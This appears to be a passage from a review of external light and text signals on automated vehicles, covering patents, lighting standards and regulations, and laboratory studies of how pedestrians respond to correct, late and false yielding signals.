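How much a lamp helps pedestrians depends on the vehicle. It adds little to a robotaxi by day, because the sensors and empty driver's seat already make the car conspicuous. It helps most on cars that are sometimes driven by a person and sometimes by the system, including level 3 cars. Even on these cars, pedestrians still have to watch the car's motion to tell whether it will stop.

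### From hundreds of ideas to a few lamps

The idea of external signals is about as old as the first driverless test cars. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015) is a patent for a car that detects a pedestrian, decides how to respond and then announces what it is doing with signs, lights or a loudspeaker. Google applied in December 2013, and the patent office granted and published the patent on 10 February 2015. Tran and colleagues call it the first known patent for an external signal, but they misdate its approval to 2025. Dey and colleagues list an older General Motors patent, but it covers alerts on devices that pedestrians carry.

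Research took off later. Tran and colleagues found very few publications before 2017, a sharp rise in 2018 and about 90 to 100 a year from 2019 to 2024. Their 620 publications cover these designs most often:

| Design | Publications |
| --- | --- |
| Lights | 163 |
| Displays with text, symbols or pictures | 153 |
| Eyes, faces and other human features | 47 |
| Sound | 44 |
| Projection on the road | 37 |
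| Devices the pedestrian wears or carries | 27 |
| Equipment in the street | 15 |

Only 20 of the 70 designs that Dey and colleagues classified had been evaluated with people. Each evaluation involved one automated vehicle and one other road user, and most took place in daylight and good weather. Their search ended in June 2019, and later studies have filled some of these gaps.

Tran and colleagues compared the research with what companies have built and what regulators have written, and found that the range of signals narrows from one to the next. Researchers and carmakers proposed a very wide range. The companies that put vehicles on the road mostly chose lamps, light bars and simple sounds, or relied on the vehicle's motion alone. Regulators have addressed even fewer types, chiefly lamps, colours and a few projections. Tran and colleagues see this as convergence on a safe minimum of "simple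 visual cues that clarify intent".

That reading is generous to the regulators. Their work on automated vehicles centres on the marker lamp, which shows whether the automated system is driving but not what the vehicle will do. Designers had focused more on yielding. Of Dey and colleagues' 70 designs, 45 signalled that the vehicle was yielding, and 16 had a separate signal for automated driving. The narrowing also does not necessarily mean that the better ideas survived. A lamp is cheap, robust and easy to specify, but that does not show that it helps anyone to cross. Tran and colleagues' account of deployment is also limited, because they searched a list of 47 companies and found few published details about vehicles in China.

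### Standards and lighting law

None of the rules Tran and colleagues list requires an automated vehicle to show pedestrians that it will yield. These rules are either non-binding guidance or lighting laws mostly written for cars with drivers. The table below draws on Tran and colleagues' survey, with dates and details from the standards bodies where they publish them.

| Document | Status | What it covers | What it leaves open |
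| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/TR 23049 | Technical report, 2018 | Vehicle states that might deserve a signal; discourages instructions | Any particular design |
| ISO/PAS 23735 | Voluntary guidance, March 2025 | Message, position, colour, brightness and fit with the vehicle's motion | Cars that a person can also drive |
| SAE J3134 | Recommended practice, 2019 | An automation marker lamp | Whether to fit one; yielding signals |
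| UN Regulation No. 149 | In force | Symbols that lamps project on the road, which must be white | Shapes and other visual details |
| FMVSS 108, the US lamp standard | In force | Colour, position, brightness and flashing of exterior lamps | Signals specific to automated vehicles |
| China's GB/T marker-lamp standard | Draft, 2023 | Specifications for the lamp | Signals of intent |
| Singapore's autonomous vehicle rules | In force, 2024 | Lighting that shows automated mode during trials | Signals of intent |

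The ISO technical report, which discusses ergonomics, dates from September 2018, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List*. Dey and colleagues cite it for the view that vehicles should avoid telling people what to do. The newer specification goes further into design, but it applies only to level 4 and 5 vehicles that never have a human driver, which ISO assumes anybody will recognise by their appearance. It therefore excludes cars that people can also drive, for which a marker lamp would be most useful. ISO also treats external communication as optional. Toyota, whose safety research centre contributed to the document, highlights its own finding that a vehicle's movement can communicate with pedestrians and may make some hardware unnecessary.

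The American lamp standard constrains design even though nobody wrote it with automated vehicles in mind. A light bar that changes colour or flashes when the car yields has to fit within limits meant for brake lamps and indicators. Canada has an equivalent standard. Tran and colleagues describe Singapore's rules inconsistently, in one place as requiring distinctive lighting and in another as allowing the authorities to impose it on trials. China's standard was still a draft when they surveyed it, and its GB/T label marks it as recommended, so it would not by itself oblige manufacturers to fit the lamp.

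Many other countries follow the regulations of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose World Forum votes on proposals from a working party on lighting. The working party has moved towards applying the same rules on ordinary lamps to automated vehicles as to others. It adopted proposals to extend Regulation No. 48, on the installation of lamps, to vehicles with an automated driving system, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects the UN's working papers.

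Regulators are allowing projection onto the road one function at a time. Countries voted 39 to none to let reversing vehicles project patterns on the road behind them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 the working party postponed a proposal to let indicators project onto the road, noting concerns from representatives of vulnerable road users. A projected zebra crossing would satisfy the rule that symbols must be white, but that alone would not make it legal. It would also require much more trust from pedestrians than a pattern behind a reversing van.

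### The UN's unfinished marker lamp

By September 2026, a UN task force drafting a new regulation for the marker lamp had not settled several basic points. In March, according to GlobalAutoRegs, its members were still discussing whether the lamp is compatible with the Vienna Convention, whether a rear lamp should be compulsory, whether roof lamps would be acceptable and how the lamp should work next to an indicator. In April, the lighting working party decided to continue the technical discussion.

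On 1 June 2026 GTB, an international group of lighting experts, proposed draft specifications, *ADS marker lamps* (2026), that would make turquoise lamps compulsory at the front and rear. The front lamp would have an intensity of 50 to 300 candela by day, to stay visible in sunlight, and 10 to 125 at night, to avoid dazzling people. It would switch on automatically in fully automated mode, and nobody could switch it by hand. If a driver could turn it on at will, pedestrians could not tell from the lamp who was driving.

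A working draft based on a revised version of the task force's June text is more cautious. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the requirements apply to lamps "if fitted", and a tentative clause would let countries prohibit them. If both provisions survive, the regulation will standardise the lamp's appearance without ensuring that pedestrians see one. A car could then carry a lamp in one country and have to go without it in the next, and pedestrians could not tell from the absence of a lamp whether a person was driving.

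The September proposal would also require the marker lamp to stay steady, without flashing or changing brightness except to dim at night, and to go out on the side where an indicator is working. A manufacturer could not, therefore, make the lamp pulse to show that the car was yielding. Many experimental light bands use cyan to show that a vehicle is stopping, because that colour was not already assigned to another signal. Once regulators assign turquoise to automated driving, a cyan yielding light would appear beside a lamp of the same colour that stays on even when the car is not going to stop. Designers would have to choose from the few colours left or use movement and position to distinguish the two signals.

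## Laboratory tests of external signals

Researchers have mostly tested external signals in laboratories, where they can repeat the same encounter many times without endangering anyone. Most tests have one pedestrian and one automated vehicle, in virtual reality or on video. The vehicle yields or drives on, with or without a signal, and the researchers keep everything else the same.

Participants either hold down a button for as long as crossing feels safe, as in some of the braking experiments, or take real steps. The button gives a continuous record but involves no walking, while stepping gives only one decision per car but also shows hesitation. The two methods seem to agree on the main point. In one Delft experiment, participants in motion-capture suits could walk across a virtual road. They walked faster on average when a yielding vehicle carried a signal, and when the vehicle did not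 yield they moved forward slightly and then held back.

Participants who see the same car with and without a signal can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. Eisele and Petzoldt avoided this in *Effects of a frontal brake light on pedestrians' willingness to cross* by splitting their online participants into two groups, one that saw only cars with a brake light on the front and one that saw only cars without it. In most of the experiments below, every participant saw both versions.

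### Half an hour at a virtual kerb

Researchers from Delft and Munich used the button method in an experiment published in 2019. Twenty-eight people with an average age of 25 wore headsets and stood beside a two-lane road with no zebra crossing. Over about half an hour, some 340 vehicles came round a corner at 50 km/h. One in seven or eight yielded. Each of these began to brake 35 m from the participant, slowed at 3.5 m/s², stopped 7.5 m away, waited 3.5 seconds and drove off.

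The vehicles had either no signal or one of four designs on the front:

- a lamp that was green while the car held its speed and turned light cyan when it was going to yield;
- a bar of light that swept from left to right when the car was going to yield;
- a smiley;
- the words DON'T WALK, which changed to WALK.

On yielding cars, the signal changed when the car was 50, 35 or 20 m away, which was before, at or after the start of braking.

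Participants held the button 65% of the time without a signal and 74 to 76% of the time with one, measured from when a yielding car was 50 m away until it drove off again. All four designs clearly increased this share compared with no signal, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance.

The gain of ten percentage points is only about 0.8 seconds of an 8.4-second approach, but it came mostly at the point in the approach where people were least sure. Without a signal, about half of the participants felt safe when the car was 50 m away, fewer than a tenth did at 20 m, and the share rose again as the car came to a stop. Pekkanen and colleagues' model of crossing decisions predicts the same dip. At 20 m, between 11 and 20 of the 28 participants held the button to show they felt safe if the signal had changed by the time braking began, compared with between one and five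 if there was no signal or it had only just changed.

When the car did not yield, participants held the button 17 to 20% of the time with a signal and 19% without one, which was not a significant difference. Just having a signal on the car therefore didn't make people reckless. The signals on these cars never changed, so the experiment didn't test a warning.

Vehicle size had a small effect. When the vehicle did not yield, participants felt safe 20% of the time in front of a Smart car and 16% of the time in front of a Ford pickup. When it yielded, the difference shrank to 1.5 percentage points, and the signals helped about equally on all vehicle sizes.

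### Why an earlier signal helps more

| Car's distance when the signal changed | Timing relative to braking | Car's speed | Time to arrival | Share of the approach that felt safe | Gain over no signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 1.1 s before | 50 km/h | 3.6 s | 79% | 1.2 s |
| 35 m | at the start | 50 km/h | 2.5 s | 76% | 0.9 s |
| 20 m | 1.3 s after | 34 km/h | 2.1 s | 70% | 0.4 s |

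At 50 m, only the signal can show that the car will stop, because the car will not begin to brake for another second. By 20 m, the car has lost a third of its speed and it will soon be obvious that it is stopping, so a signal adds less.

Signaling earlier has diminishing returns. When the signal changed with the car 50 m away instead of 35 m, participants had 1.1 seconds more warning but felt safe for only about 0.3 seconds longer. One reason may be that half of them felt safe at 50 m regardless of the signal, so the earlier change could only reassure the other half.

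A pedestrian who steps out after the signal changes but before the car visibly slows is relying on the signal alone. That was harmless in this experiment because the signal was always correct.

### Words, lights and first encounters

Participants saw each design on nine yielding cars in a row, so their responses show how quickly they learned it. WALK worked from the first car. People felt safe for significantly less time with the first car than with the ninth when the cars used the lamp, the sweeping bar or the smiley. Averaged over all nine cars, the designs were about equal.

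Afterwards, the researchers showed screenshots of each signal in both states and asked the 28 participants whether they would feel safe to cross:

| Signal | "Yes" when the car was yielding | "Yes" when it was not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WALK / DON'T WALK | 27 | 1 |
| Smiley | 22 | 1 |
| Lamp, cyan / green | 18 | 7 |
| Sweeping bar | 17 | 4 |

A quarter of the participants said they would feel safe in front of a car with its green lamp on, even though the lamp meant that the car was holding its speed and they had watched dozens of cars drive past with it lit. This supports the worry that people read green on a car as permission to walk.

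Twenty-three of the 28 participants ranked having no signal last. The words were the clearest signal, but on average participants ranked them lowest of the four signals and the smiley highest.

The result is now commonly used to argue for text. However, WALK was the only signal that used words and also the only one that told pedestrians what to do, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences made it easy.

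Text also held people's gaze longer than a flashing light did in an experiment by Eisma, van Gent and de Winter, which Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI*. In the Delft and Munich experiment, three participants complained that they could not read the text from far away, though they blamed the headset's resolution. Xiao and colleagues suggest using a light to give early notice and text once the car is closer. In a video study with 29 people, both sound and light helped participants understand that a vehicle was yielding.

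### When the signal and the movement disagree

In *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021) combined signals with different ways of driving to find out whether pedestrians follow the signal or the car's movement. Signals did most to convince people that a car was yielding when it was slow enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough to leave doubt about whether it would stop. When the signal contradicted the car's movement, people relied on the movement.

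In a doctoral thesis reporting five experiments, Eisele concluded that signals can change whether people cross, but that speed and distance remain crucial and people's understanding of a signal depends on the situation. A Spanish crosswalk experiment in 2024 varied both the signal and the braking. Participants felt safer when the car showed a signal and braked gently, and their measured crossing decisions also showed that the signal was effective when combined with gentle braking.

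Lee (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're stopping for*, showed 30 people in virtual-reality headsets cars with a familiar signal, a novel signal or no signal. Some of the cars yielded and others did not. People could tell from the braking alone which cars were yielding, but the familiar signal made them more likely to cross whether or not the car was yielding, and it led to more collisions.

The two findings may be compatible. Pedestrians can trust a car's movement over its signal only once they can see that movement. If the signal comes on while the car is still far away, a person who already knows what it means may start crossing before the car's movement shows whether the signal is correct. Familiarity with a signal would then make it more useful when it is correct and more dangerous when it is wrong.

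Lee's participants became more careful as the trials went on and learned not to rely on the signal alone. In the Delft and Munich experiment, people became more willing to cross, probably because the signals there were always right, while in Lee's experiment a signal could appear on a car that did not stop. *External Human Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* warns that long experience of reliable signals could lead to overreliance.

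### Fast and slow flashing

Xiao and colleagues tested three features of light signals separately, which designers rarely do. They filmed a real car approaching at 30 km/h and edited white lights onto its front. The lights covered a small or a large area, flashed or swept outwards, and repeated every quarter or every half second. The car either held its speed or braked, and it started 2.5 or 5 seconds away. Forty students pressed a key if they would cross. Each saw only one of the eight light designs per week.

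| | Crossed when the car held its speed | Crossed when it braked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast light | 45% | 85% |
| Slow light | 61% | 93% |
| Car 2.5 s away | 41% | 85% |
| Car 5 s away | 65% | 94% |

Fast lights discourage people from crossing. Some participants compared them to headlights that drivers flash to hurry others along, and more than half mentioned emergency vehicles. When the car held its speed, fewer people crossed with flashing lights than with sweeping ones (48% against 58%), and slightly fewer with large lights than with small ones (50% against 56%).

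The paper misstates two of these results. Its abstract links faster lights to more crossing, but the counts show the reverse. Its text describes the totals for the two time gaps, 262 and 417 out of 640 each, as decisions not to cross. They must be crossings, because they add up to 679 and people waited in only 601 of the 1,280 trials in which the car held its speed. People therefore crossed more often when the car was further away.

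In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, a slow light roughly doubled the odds of crossing compared with a fast light, both when the car held its speed (1.9 times) and when it braked (2.3 times). They conclude that lights matter less once a car is visibly braking, and the gap in crossing rates between slow and fast lights did fall from 16 to 8 percentage points. But almost everybody crossed in front of a braking car, which left little room for a difference, so the data do not show that braking makes people ignore the light.

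The experiment also had no version without a light, so it cannot show whether any of the lights is better than none. Each video ended with the car stopped 2.5 m from the viewer, even if it had approached at a constant speed, so no participant saw a car drive past. Each participant made 64 key presses, but the statistical tests treated every press as if it came from a different person, which makes small effects look more certain than they are.

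A larger light also made participants more confident that the car had detected them. They put the likelihood at 73% with a large light and 66% with a small one, although the lights carried no information about detection and participants could only have inferred it.

### A signal that comes on when it is needed

Most signals come on at a fixed distance, whether or not the pedestrian is unsure. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a signal designed to detect uncertainty before coming on.

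The system starts by calculating how quickly a pedestrian would have to change speed to reach the point where the two paths cross at the same moment as the car. If the car will reach that point in T seconds, and the pedestrian is d metres from it and walking at speed v, the required rate is 2(d − vT)/T². Somebody 3 m from the point and walking at 1.4 m/s, with the car 4 seconds away, would have to slow down at 0.3 m/s². They are on course to get there first and will probably go. If the car is 1.5 seconds away, they would have to speed up at 0.8 m/s² and will probably wait.

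The system makes the same calculation for the car. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from these quantities who would go first, using 275 encounters in drone footage of junctions without traffic lights. It was right about 95% of the time for pedestrians. If one party is predicted to go and the other to wait, the signal stays off. If both are predicted to wait, or both to go, the car shows WALK or DON'T WALK.

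In a virtual reality test, 32 people faced an automated car approaching at 25 km/h and another car in the opposite lane. When the automated car yielded without a signal, they set off 6.9 seconds after first looking at it. They set off after 5.4 seconds with a signal that always came on at 25 m, and after 4.8 seconds with the adaptive signal. Without a signal, many people seem to have waited until the car had almost stopped or was standing still, which took about six seconds from the start of its approach.

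Both signals saved time, but it is less certain that the adaptive one saved more than the fixed one. The difference between them was 0.65 seconds, while individual participants differed from the average by about two seconds. The paper's tests treat the conditions as if different people had taken part in each, and on such a test a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The adaptive signal also came on in every trial in which the car yielded, so any advantage on those trials could only have come from its timing.

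The adaptive signal had a clearer effect on attention. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated their attention to the surrounding traffic at 7.3 with no signal, 6.3 with the fixed signal and 7.0 with the adaptive one. When the car was not going to yield, the adaptive signal came on in only 17 of 32 trials, because the pedestrian already seemed to be waiting in the others. A signal that stays off when nobody needs it may leave people freer to look for other cars, but pedestrians who have learned to expect DON'T WALK from cars that are not stopping could misread a dark display.

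### One design for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Drivers and cyclists also need to know what an automated vehicle will do, and a car could hardly carry a separate signal for each group. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one design would work for them and for pedestrians. Forty people aged 21 to 30 each took part as a pedestrian, as a driver at the wheel of an ordinary car and as a cyclist on a real bicycle fixed in place. A cyan band around all four sides of the automated car pulsed slowly to show that the car was yielding. In some scenes other people stood nearby, and in others somebody crossed the participant's path.

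Ratings rose in all three roles. On average across the roles, the signal raised the feeling of safety from 0.6 to 1.6 on a scale from −3 to +3, and trust from 3.0 to 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. It cut mental effort from 10.2 to 7.8 on a scale from 1 to 20.

The signal's effect on behavior was less uniform. Pedestrians took about as long to enter the road with the signal as without it. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner when the automated car had a signal, but cyclists entered it 1.4 seconds later. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve everybody, and the ratings support that conclusion, but the timings suggest that the same light may speed up one group and slow down another. Cyclists may have been slower because they looked at the signal for longer. In two of the three kinds of scene, they spent more of their time looking at automated cars when those cars had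 the signal.

The lack of an effect on pedestrians may be due to timing. According to a picture caption, the band blinks once the car has fully stopped, and participants complained that it came on at the last second. By then, the car's motion has already shown pedestrians what it will do. Colley and colleagues recommend that future signals start while the car is still three to five seconds away, which agrees with the Delft and Munich result that earlier signals help more.

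There is also reason for some caution about the ratings. The introductory text in the appendix told participants that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross, although Colley and colleagues write that they did not explain the signal, to see whether people would understand it unaided. Before the other scenes, participants read that the automated vehicles would not communicate with them through a display. People who have just read that one car will communicate and another will not are likely to rate the first one higher. The automated car also yielded in every scene, so trusting it was always the right choice.

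### Marking a car as automated

A label that only identifies a car as automated seems to affect pedestrians much less than a signal that the car will yield. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues had 24 people face a car with a "self-driving" sign and an ordinary-looking car, both driven by a hidden human. Neither the gap people needed before they would cross nor the stress they reported differed significantly between the two cars. Most said afterwards that they had noticed the difference in appearance.

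A permanent sign could affect people only through their beliefs about automated cars in general, and with 24 participants the trial could have missed a modest effect.

### What a headset leaves out

Participants in laboratory tests are in no danger of being run over. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, a review of early experiments, suggested that this may partly explain why signals do better in screen-based tests than on physical prototypes, though it still described their benefit as real.

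People can be bolder when they press a key than when they walk. In Xiao and colleagues' videos, 41% of decisions were to cross in front of a car that was 2.5 seconds away and holding its speed. In Tian and colleagues' walk-in simulator, only about 5% took a two-second gap and about a quarter took a three-second gap. The comparison is rough, because Xiao and colleagues' participants had also seen that the car always stopped in the end. Even so, key presses are weak evidence of how many people would step off a real kerb.

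Laboratory participants are also unusually attentive. Xiao and colleagues showed a red dot for two seconds to mark where the car would appear. Sun and colleagues told people which of two cars was automated and that it might display a message. Colley and colleagues told pedestrians that one of the vehicles would stop for them. Somebody on a real street may be talking, looking at a phone or watching a child, and may miss the signal. None of these experiments measured how often that would happen.

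Some recent experiments have added other traffic. In Colley and colleagues' study, pedestrians took about 18 seconds to enter the road when a cyclist crossed their path, compared with 13 to 14 seconds otherwise, so other people affected them more than the signal did. Even in that study, only one car stopped for one person. The experiments do not show what happens when several automated cars arrive together with different signals, or when one signal reaches several people who want to go different ways.

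The participants were also mostly young. Their average age was 25 in both the Delft and Munich experiment and Colley and colleagues' experiment, and 22 in Xiao and colleagues'. Older people may need longer to notice and interpret a light, and children may misunderstand it. These two groups also have the most trouble judging a car's speed, so a signal might help them more than it helps students, or mislead them more easily.

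## Tests where the signal is wrong, missed or meant for someone else

In most laboratory tests, the car stops whenever it signals that it will, so participants are always right to trust the signal. A few researchers have instead switched the signal on and let the car drive past, to see how many people step out.

### The 19th time the strip lit up

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in the Leeds walk-in simulator, reported in 2020 in *External Human Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each faced a car that came round a corner at 48 km/h towards a single lane 4.2 m wide, 50 times. The car stopped 3 m short of them in two thirds of the ordinary trials, and in three quarters of those stops a white strip around the car pulsed to show that it was yielding. The strip stayed dark in the ordinary trials where the car drove past.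 Participants read in the consent form that a lit strip meant the car was yielding and that a car with a dark strip might or might not stop.

The strip came on one second before the car began to brake for half of the participants, and one second after for the other half. By trial 36, everybody had seen the strip light up 18 times, and the car had stopped every time. In trial 37 the strip came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept its speed. A car at 48 km/h covers 38 m in about 2.8 seconds, and crossing that lane at 1.4 m/s takes 3.0 seconds, so even somebody who set off at once would still have been in the lane when the car arrived.

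| People on the road when the car passed | Strip usually lit before braking (28 people) | Strip usually lit after braking began (25 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First false signal (trial 37) | 10 | 9 |
| Second false signal (trial 50) | 0 | 5 |

At the first false signal, 36% of participants were on the road. In the twelve earlier trials in which the car drove past with its strip dark, this had happened only four times among the 53 participants. Almost all participants walked up to the edge and stopped, and some stepped into the road once the strip lit up. Some of those who stepped out saw that the car was not slowing and stepped back. Others were more than a metre into the lane when the car arrived, and it hit them.

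The table leaves out seven of the original 60 participants, who repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding. That seems fair because they were not relying on the strip, and including them gave much the same results.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. When the signal was false, the averages for the two groups fell to between 1.6 and 2.4. They recovered as soon as the strip was right again, though not fully among people used to the early signal, who trusted the car less in the next twelve trials than in the twelve before the fault. Both groups also stepped out later than before.

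Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early signal to make people more reliant, but only people in the other group still stepped out at the second false signal. They suggest that people who saw the strip early had time to learn to wait for the car to slow. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, and it rests on five people. The overall fall from 36% to 9% is clearer. One bad experience taught many participants to check the car, but on a real street that experience could be fatal.

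The 36% is the share who stepped out once a fault had occurred. The harm added by signals on a street would also depend on how often faults occur, which a simulator cannot measure. Participants saw only eighteen correct signals in under an hour, so people who see them for years could rely on them more.

The figure also applies to people who had noticed the signal. In pilot tests, some participants missed a fainter strip, so the researchers made it brighter. People who miss a signal are neither misled nor helped by it. A signal bright enough to be noticed is also visible to nearby people it isn't meant for.

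### How a working signal leads to the same mistake

The Leeds fault was staged, but a vehicle with working lights can produce the same effect. Kaleefathullah and colleagues give the example of a car that signals because it is stopping for somebody else.

Suppose a car at 50 km/h detects a pedestrian and brakes at 2.5 m/s² to stop in front of them, which takes 38.6 m. A second pedestrian, whom the car has not detected, is standing 15 m before the stopping point. When the signal comes on, the car is braking and is 23.6 m from this person. If they think the signal is for them and step out, the car reaches them 2.1 seconds later at 31 km/h, but they need 2.5 seconds to clear a 3.5 m lane.

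Watching the car's motion gives this second pedestrian only limited protection, because people are poor at judging braking. The car would have to brake at 4.1 m/s² instead of 2.5 to stop before reaching them. Emergency braking might still save them if the car detects them once they are on the road.

In Lee's headset experiment, in which a familiar signal led to more collisions, the car was either yielding to the participant or slowing for a red traffic light 34 m beyond them, where other cars were already queuing. In both cases the signal came on as braking began. When slowing for the light, the car passed the participant's position at about 27 km/h.

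Without a signal, participants started to cross while the car was between 39 m and 6 m away in 21% of trials in which it was yielding and 11% of trials in which it was slowing for a traffic light. Flashing headlights raised these shares to 34% and 17%. Of the 14 collisions, 11 happened in the 174 trials in which the headlights flashed and the car was not yielding. Only five of the 29 people analysed had collisions, and most of these came early in the experiment.

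When nobody had explained a slowly pulsing cyan band to participants, it had little effect on when they crossed. In Leeds, where the consent form had explained the strip, a third of people stepped into the road in response to it. People seem to rely too much on a signal only if they understand it, so making a signal clearer also makes its errors more dangerous.

People can also learn from experience to rely less on signals that are often wrong. Lee cites research in which Malaysian drivers, who are used to unreliable turn indicators, judged other drivers' intentions more by how their vehicles moved, while British drivers relied heavily on the indicators. If the same holds for pedestrians, a signal that is wrong once in ten thousand times will catch more people off guard each time it fails than one that is wrong once in ten.

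### Faults that did not draw people into the road

*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) found no such effect. Eighteen people wearing virtual reality headsets each tried twelve times to cross in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h. The car displayed a green walking figure when it was going to stop and a yellow hand when it was not. For nine of the participants, the display was wrong on the ninth attempt, and all nine waited. In the other 207 attempts, everyone did what the display indicated.

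Some of the nine saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped, so waiting was harmless for them. Only four or five saw the green figure on a car that drove on. If each of them had the same 36% chance of stepping out as people in Leeds, there would still be an 11 to 17% chance that none did. The two results are therefore compatible, though the slower car and shorter practice may also have contributed to the difference.

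The problem with the yellow hand was different. People stood waiting in front of a car that had stopped for them. Afterwards, only two of the nine said the car had not behaved as expected.

Holländer and colleagues conclude that a single fault severely affects how safe people feel. Their average ratings drop sharply on the ninth attempt and recover on the tenth, but their significance tests don't support the conclusion. The tests compare all the ratings from the two groups, and the group that experienced a fault gave higher ratings overall (4.3 against 3.9 out of 5 for safety).

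Older people may react differently. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, showed videos of a car in a car park to 19 people aged 18 to 40 and 17 people aged 65 or over. A steady light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would yield. Average trust rose from 4.8 to 5.3 on a 7-point scale after 18 correct signals, then fell to 4.0 after 18 more videos, six of which showed a wrong signal.

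The older group trusted the signal more overall (5.2 against 4.3), and its ratings of the signal's usefulness fell less after the faults. Hensch and colleagues also cite an experiment with an automated decision aid, in which older users adjusted their trust less than younger ones when the aid failed. That is worrying because older pedestrians are more likely to be badly hurt if a car hits them.

The faults in the car park were mild, however. When the sweeping light was wrong, the car drove past the empty parking space that participants imagined crossing. In the other kind of fault, the car turned into the space with only its steady light on. No participant saw a car that signalled it would yield and then drove at them, so the ratings may be a poor guide to how older people would behave in the Leeds situation.

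### Two lanes, two pedestrians

A correct signal can also mislead when several people see it. Suppose a one-way street has two lanes, each 3.5 m wide. A car has stopped in the left lane, and another is approaching in the right lane at 50 km/h and will not stop. One person wants to cross from the left kerb and another from the right, both at 1.4 m/s.

| | From the left kerb | From the right kerb |
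| --- | --- | --- |
| When they are in the moving car's lane | 2.5 to 5 s after setting off | 0 to 2.5 s after setting off |
| Where the moving car must be, when they set off, to reach them there | 35 to 69 m away | less than 35 m away |
| "WALK" on the stopped car | right for half the street | wrong |
| "STOPPING" on the stopped car | true of their first lane only | true of their second lane only |

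The person on the left is safe for two and a half seconds but may not be after that, and the stopped car may hide the moving one from them. The person on the right can see the moving car clearly but can also see a message that seems to invite them to cross. If the moving car has a display too, both people see two conflicting messages and must work out which lane each one applies to.

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people aged 20 to 28 tried to cross a virtual-reality street with two lanes of automated cars travelling at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. The cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. In each lane, the cars showed no message, an intent message ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"), which gave 18 combinations. An eye tracker in the headset recorded where people looked.

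People were misled mainly when the yielding cars were in the farther lane, as they are for the person on the right kerb in the table. In these unequal situations, instructions misled people more often than intent messages did. Intent messages took more mental effort and drew more looks, both to the signal on the nearer car and to vehicles in the other lane. Designers have long warned that displays on many vehicles would scatter pedestrians' attention, and this is some evidence that they do.

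Ye and colleagues counted a participant as misled if they looked at the non-yielding cars and waited less time than was normal in comparable trials without a misleading signal. This count probably includes some sound decisions, because people also look briefly and set off quickly when they have correctly spotted a gap. The instructions also asked participants to pay attention to information displayed on the vehicles, which must have increased the time they spent looking at it.

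### Streets where only some vehicles carry signals

Vehicles will probably get signals gradually, so for years pedestrians would meet cars with and without them in the same traffic. A car showing no signal could then be one that is not yielding, has a failed signal or never had one. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* points out that researchers have paid very little attention to what pedestrians conclude when a signal does not come on.

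In the Leeds experiment, a quarter of the yielding cars kept their strips dark to imitate mixed traffic. People entered the road later in front of these cars than in front of yielding cars with lit strips. Some of that difference is the benefit of the signal, but some may be a new disadvantage for cars without one, if people used to a lit strip take a dark one to mean the car won't yield. The experiment had no group that never saw a strip, so it cannot separate the two effects.

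In *Assessing the Impact of Risk-Warning eHMI Information Content on Pedestrian Mental Workload* (2025), researchers at the University of Nottingham Ningbo China showed 24 people videos of lines of vehicles and asked them to choose gaps to cross. Either all or only some of the vehicles had a signal, which showed whether the risk of crossing was low, medium or high, based on how soon the vehicle would arrive. A version with all three levels helped people reject short gaps and accept long ones better than four simpler versions did. When only some vehicles had signals, people also found it less mentally demanding than a version that showed only medium and high risk.

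A signal that showed only low risk did about as well as the three-level one. It also has an advantage in mixed traffic that the experiment did not set out to test. Because the light appears only when it is safe to cross, a vehicle showing no light means "wait" whether or not it has a signal. A light that appeared only when it was dangerous to cross could lead pedestrians to assume that any vehicle without the equipment was safe.

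*Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) suggests that linked automated vehicles could yield and signal at the same time, and that one projected crossing could span both lanes. This would solve the two-lane problem on a street where every vehicle is linked. But if the car in the second lane has a human driver, projecting a crossing across both lanes would be worse than projecting none, unless the linked vehicles detect that car and hold the projection back.

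### What the proposed remedies would fix

The most common proposal is to replace "walk" with "stopping", and Ye and colleagues' results partly support it because intent messages misled fewer people. But the Leeds strip and Lee's headlights were already intent messages, and people still walked in front of the cars. People may also misread the new wording. De Winter and Dodou list signals that people could not classify as instruction or intent, including the word "GO", arrows and a red lamp. They also report the argument that instructions are as safe as a pedestrian traffic light if the vehicle can establish that crossing is safe. A car, however, can't stop traffic in other lanes as a traffic light does.

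Aiming the signal at one person would be the most direct way to show whom it addresses. But two people standing a metre apart are less than two degrees apart as seen from a car 30 m away, and the car would have to keep the beam on the right one as it moved. De Winter and Dodou find that several research groups have worked on addressing one person among many, but none has solved the problem. If aiming worked, the undetected pedestrian in the example above would correctly see no signal, but would still see the car slowing down.

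A signal connected to the brakes would prevent the fault staged in Leeds, because it could not come on while a car was holding its speed. Little benefit would be lost by waiting for the braking to begin, since people in the Delft and Munich experiment gained only slightly more from a signal that came on about a second earlier. The connection would not help the undetected pedestrian, because the car in that case is braking, or the people in Lee's experiment, where the signal already started with the braking. The Leeds participants had seen the strip come on only after braking had begun, but this did not teach them to check for braking, as 9 of 25 still followed the first false signal.

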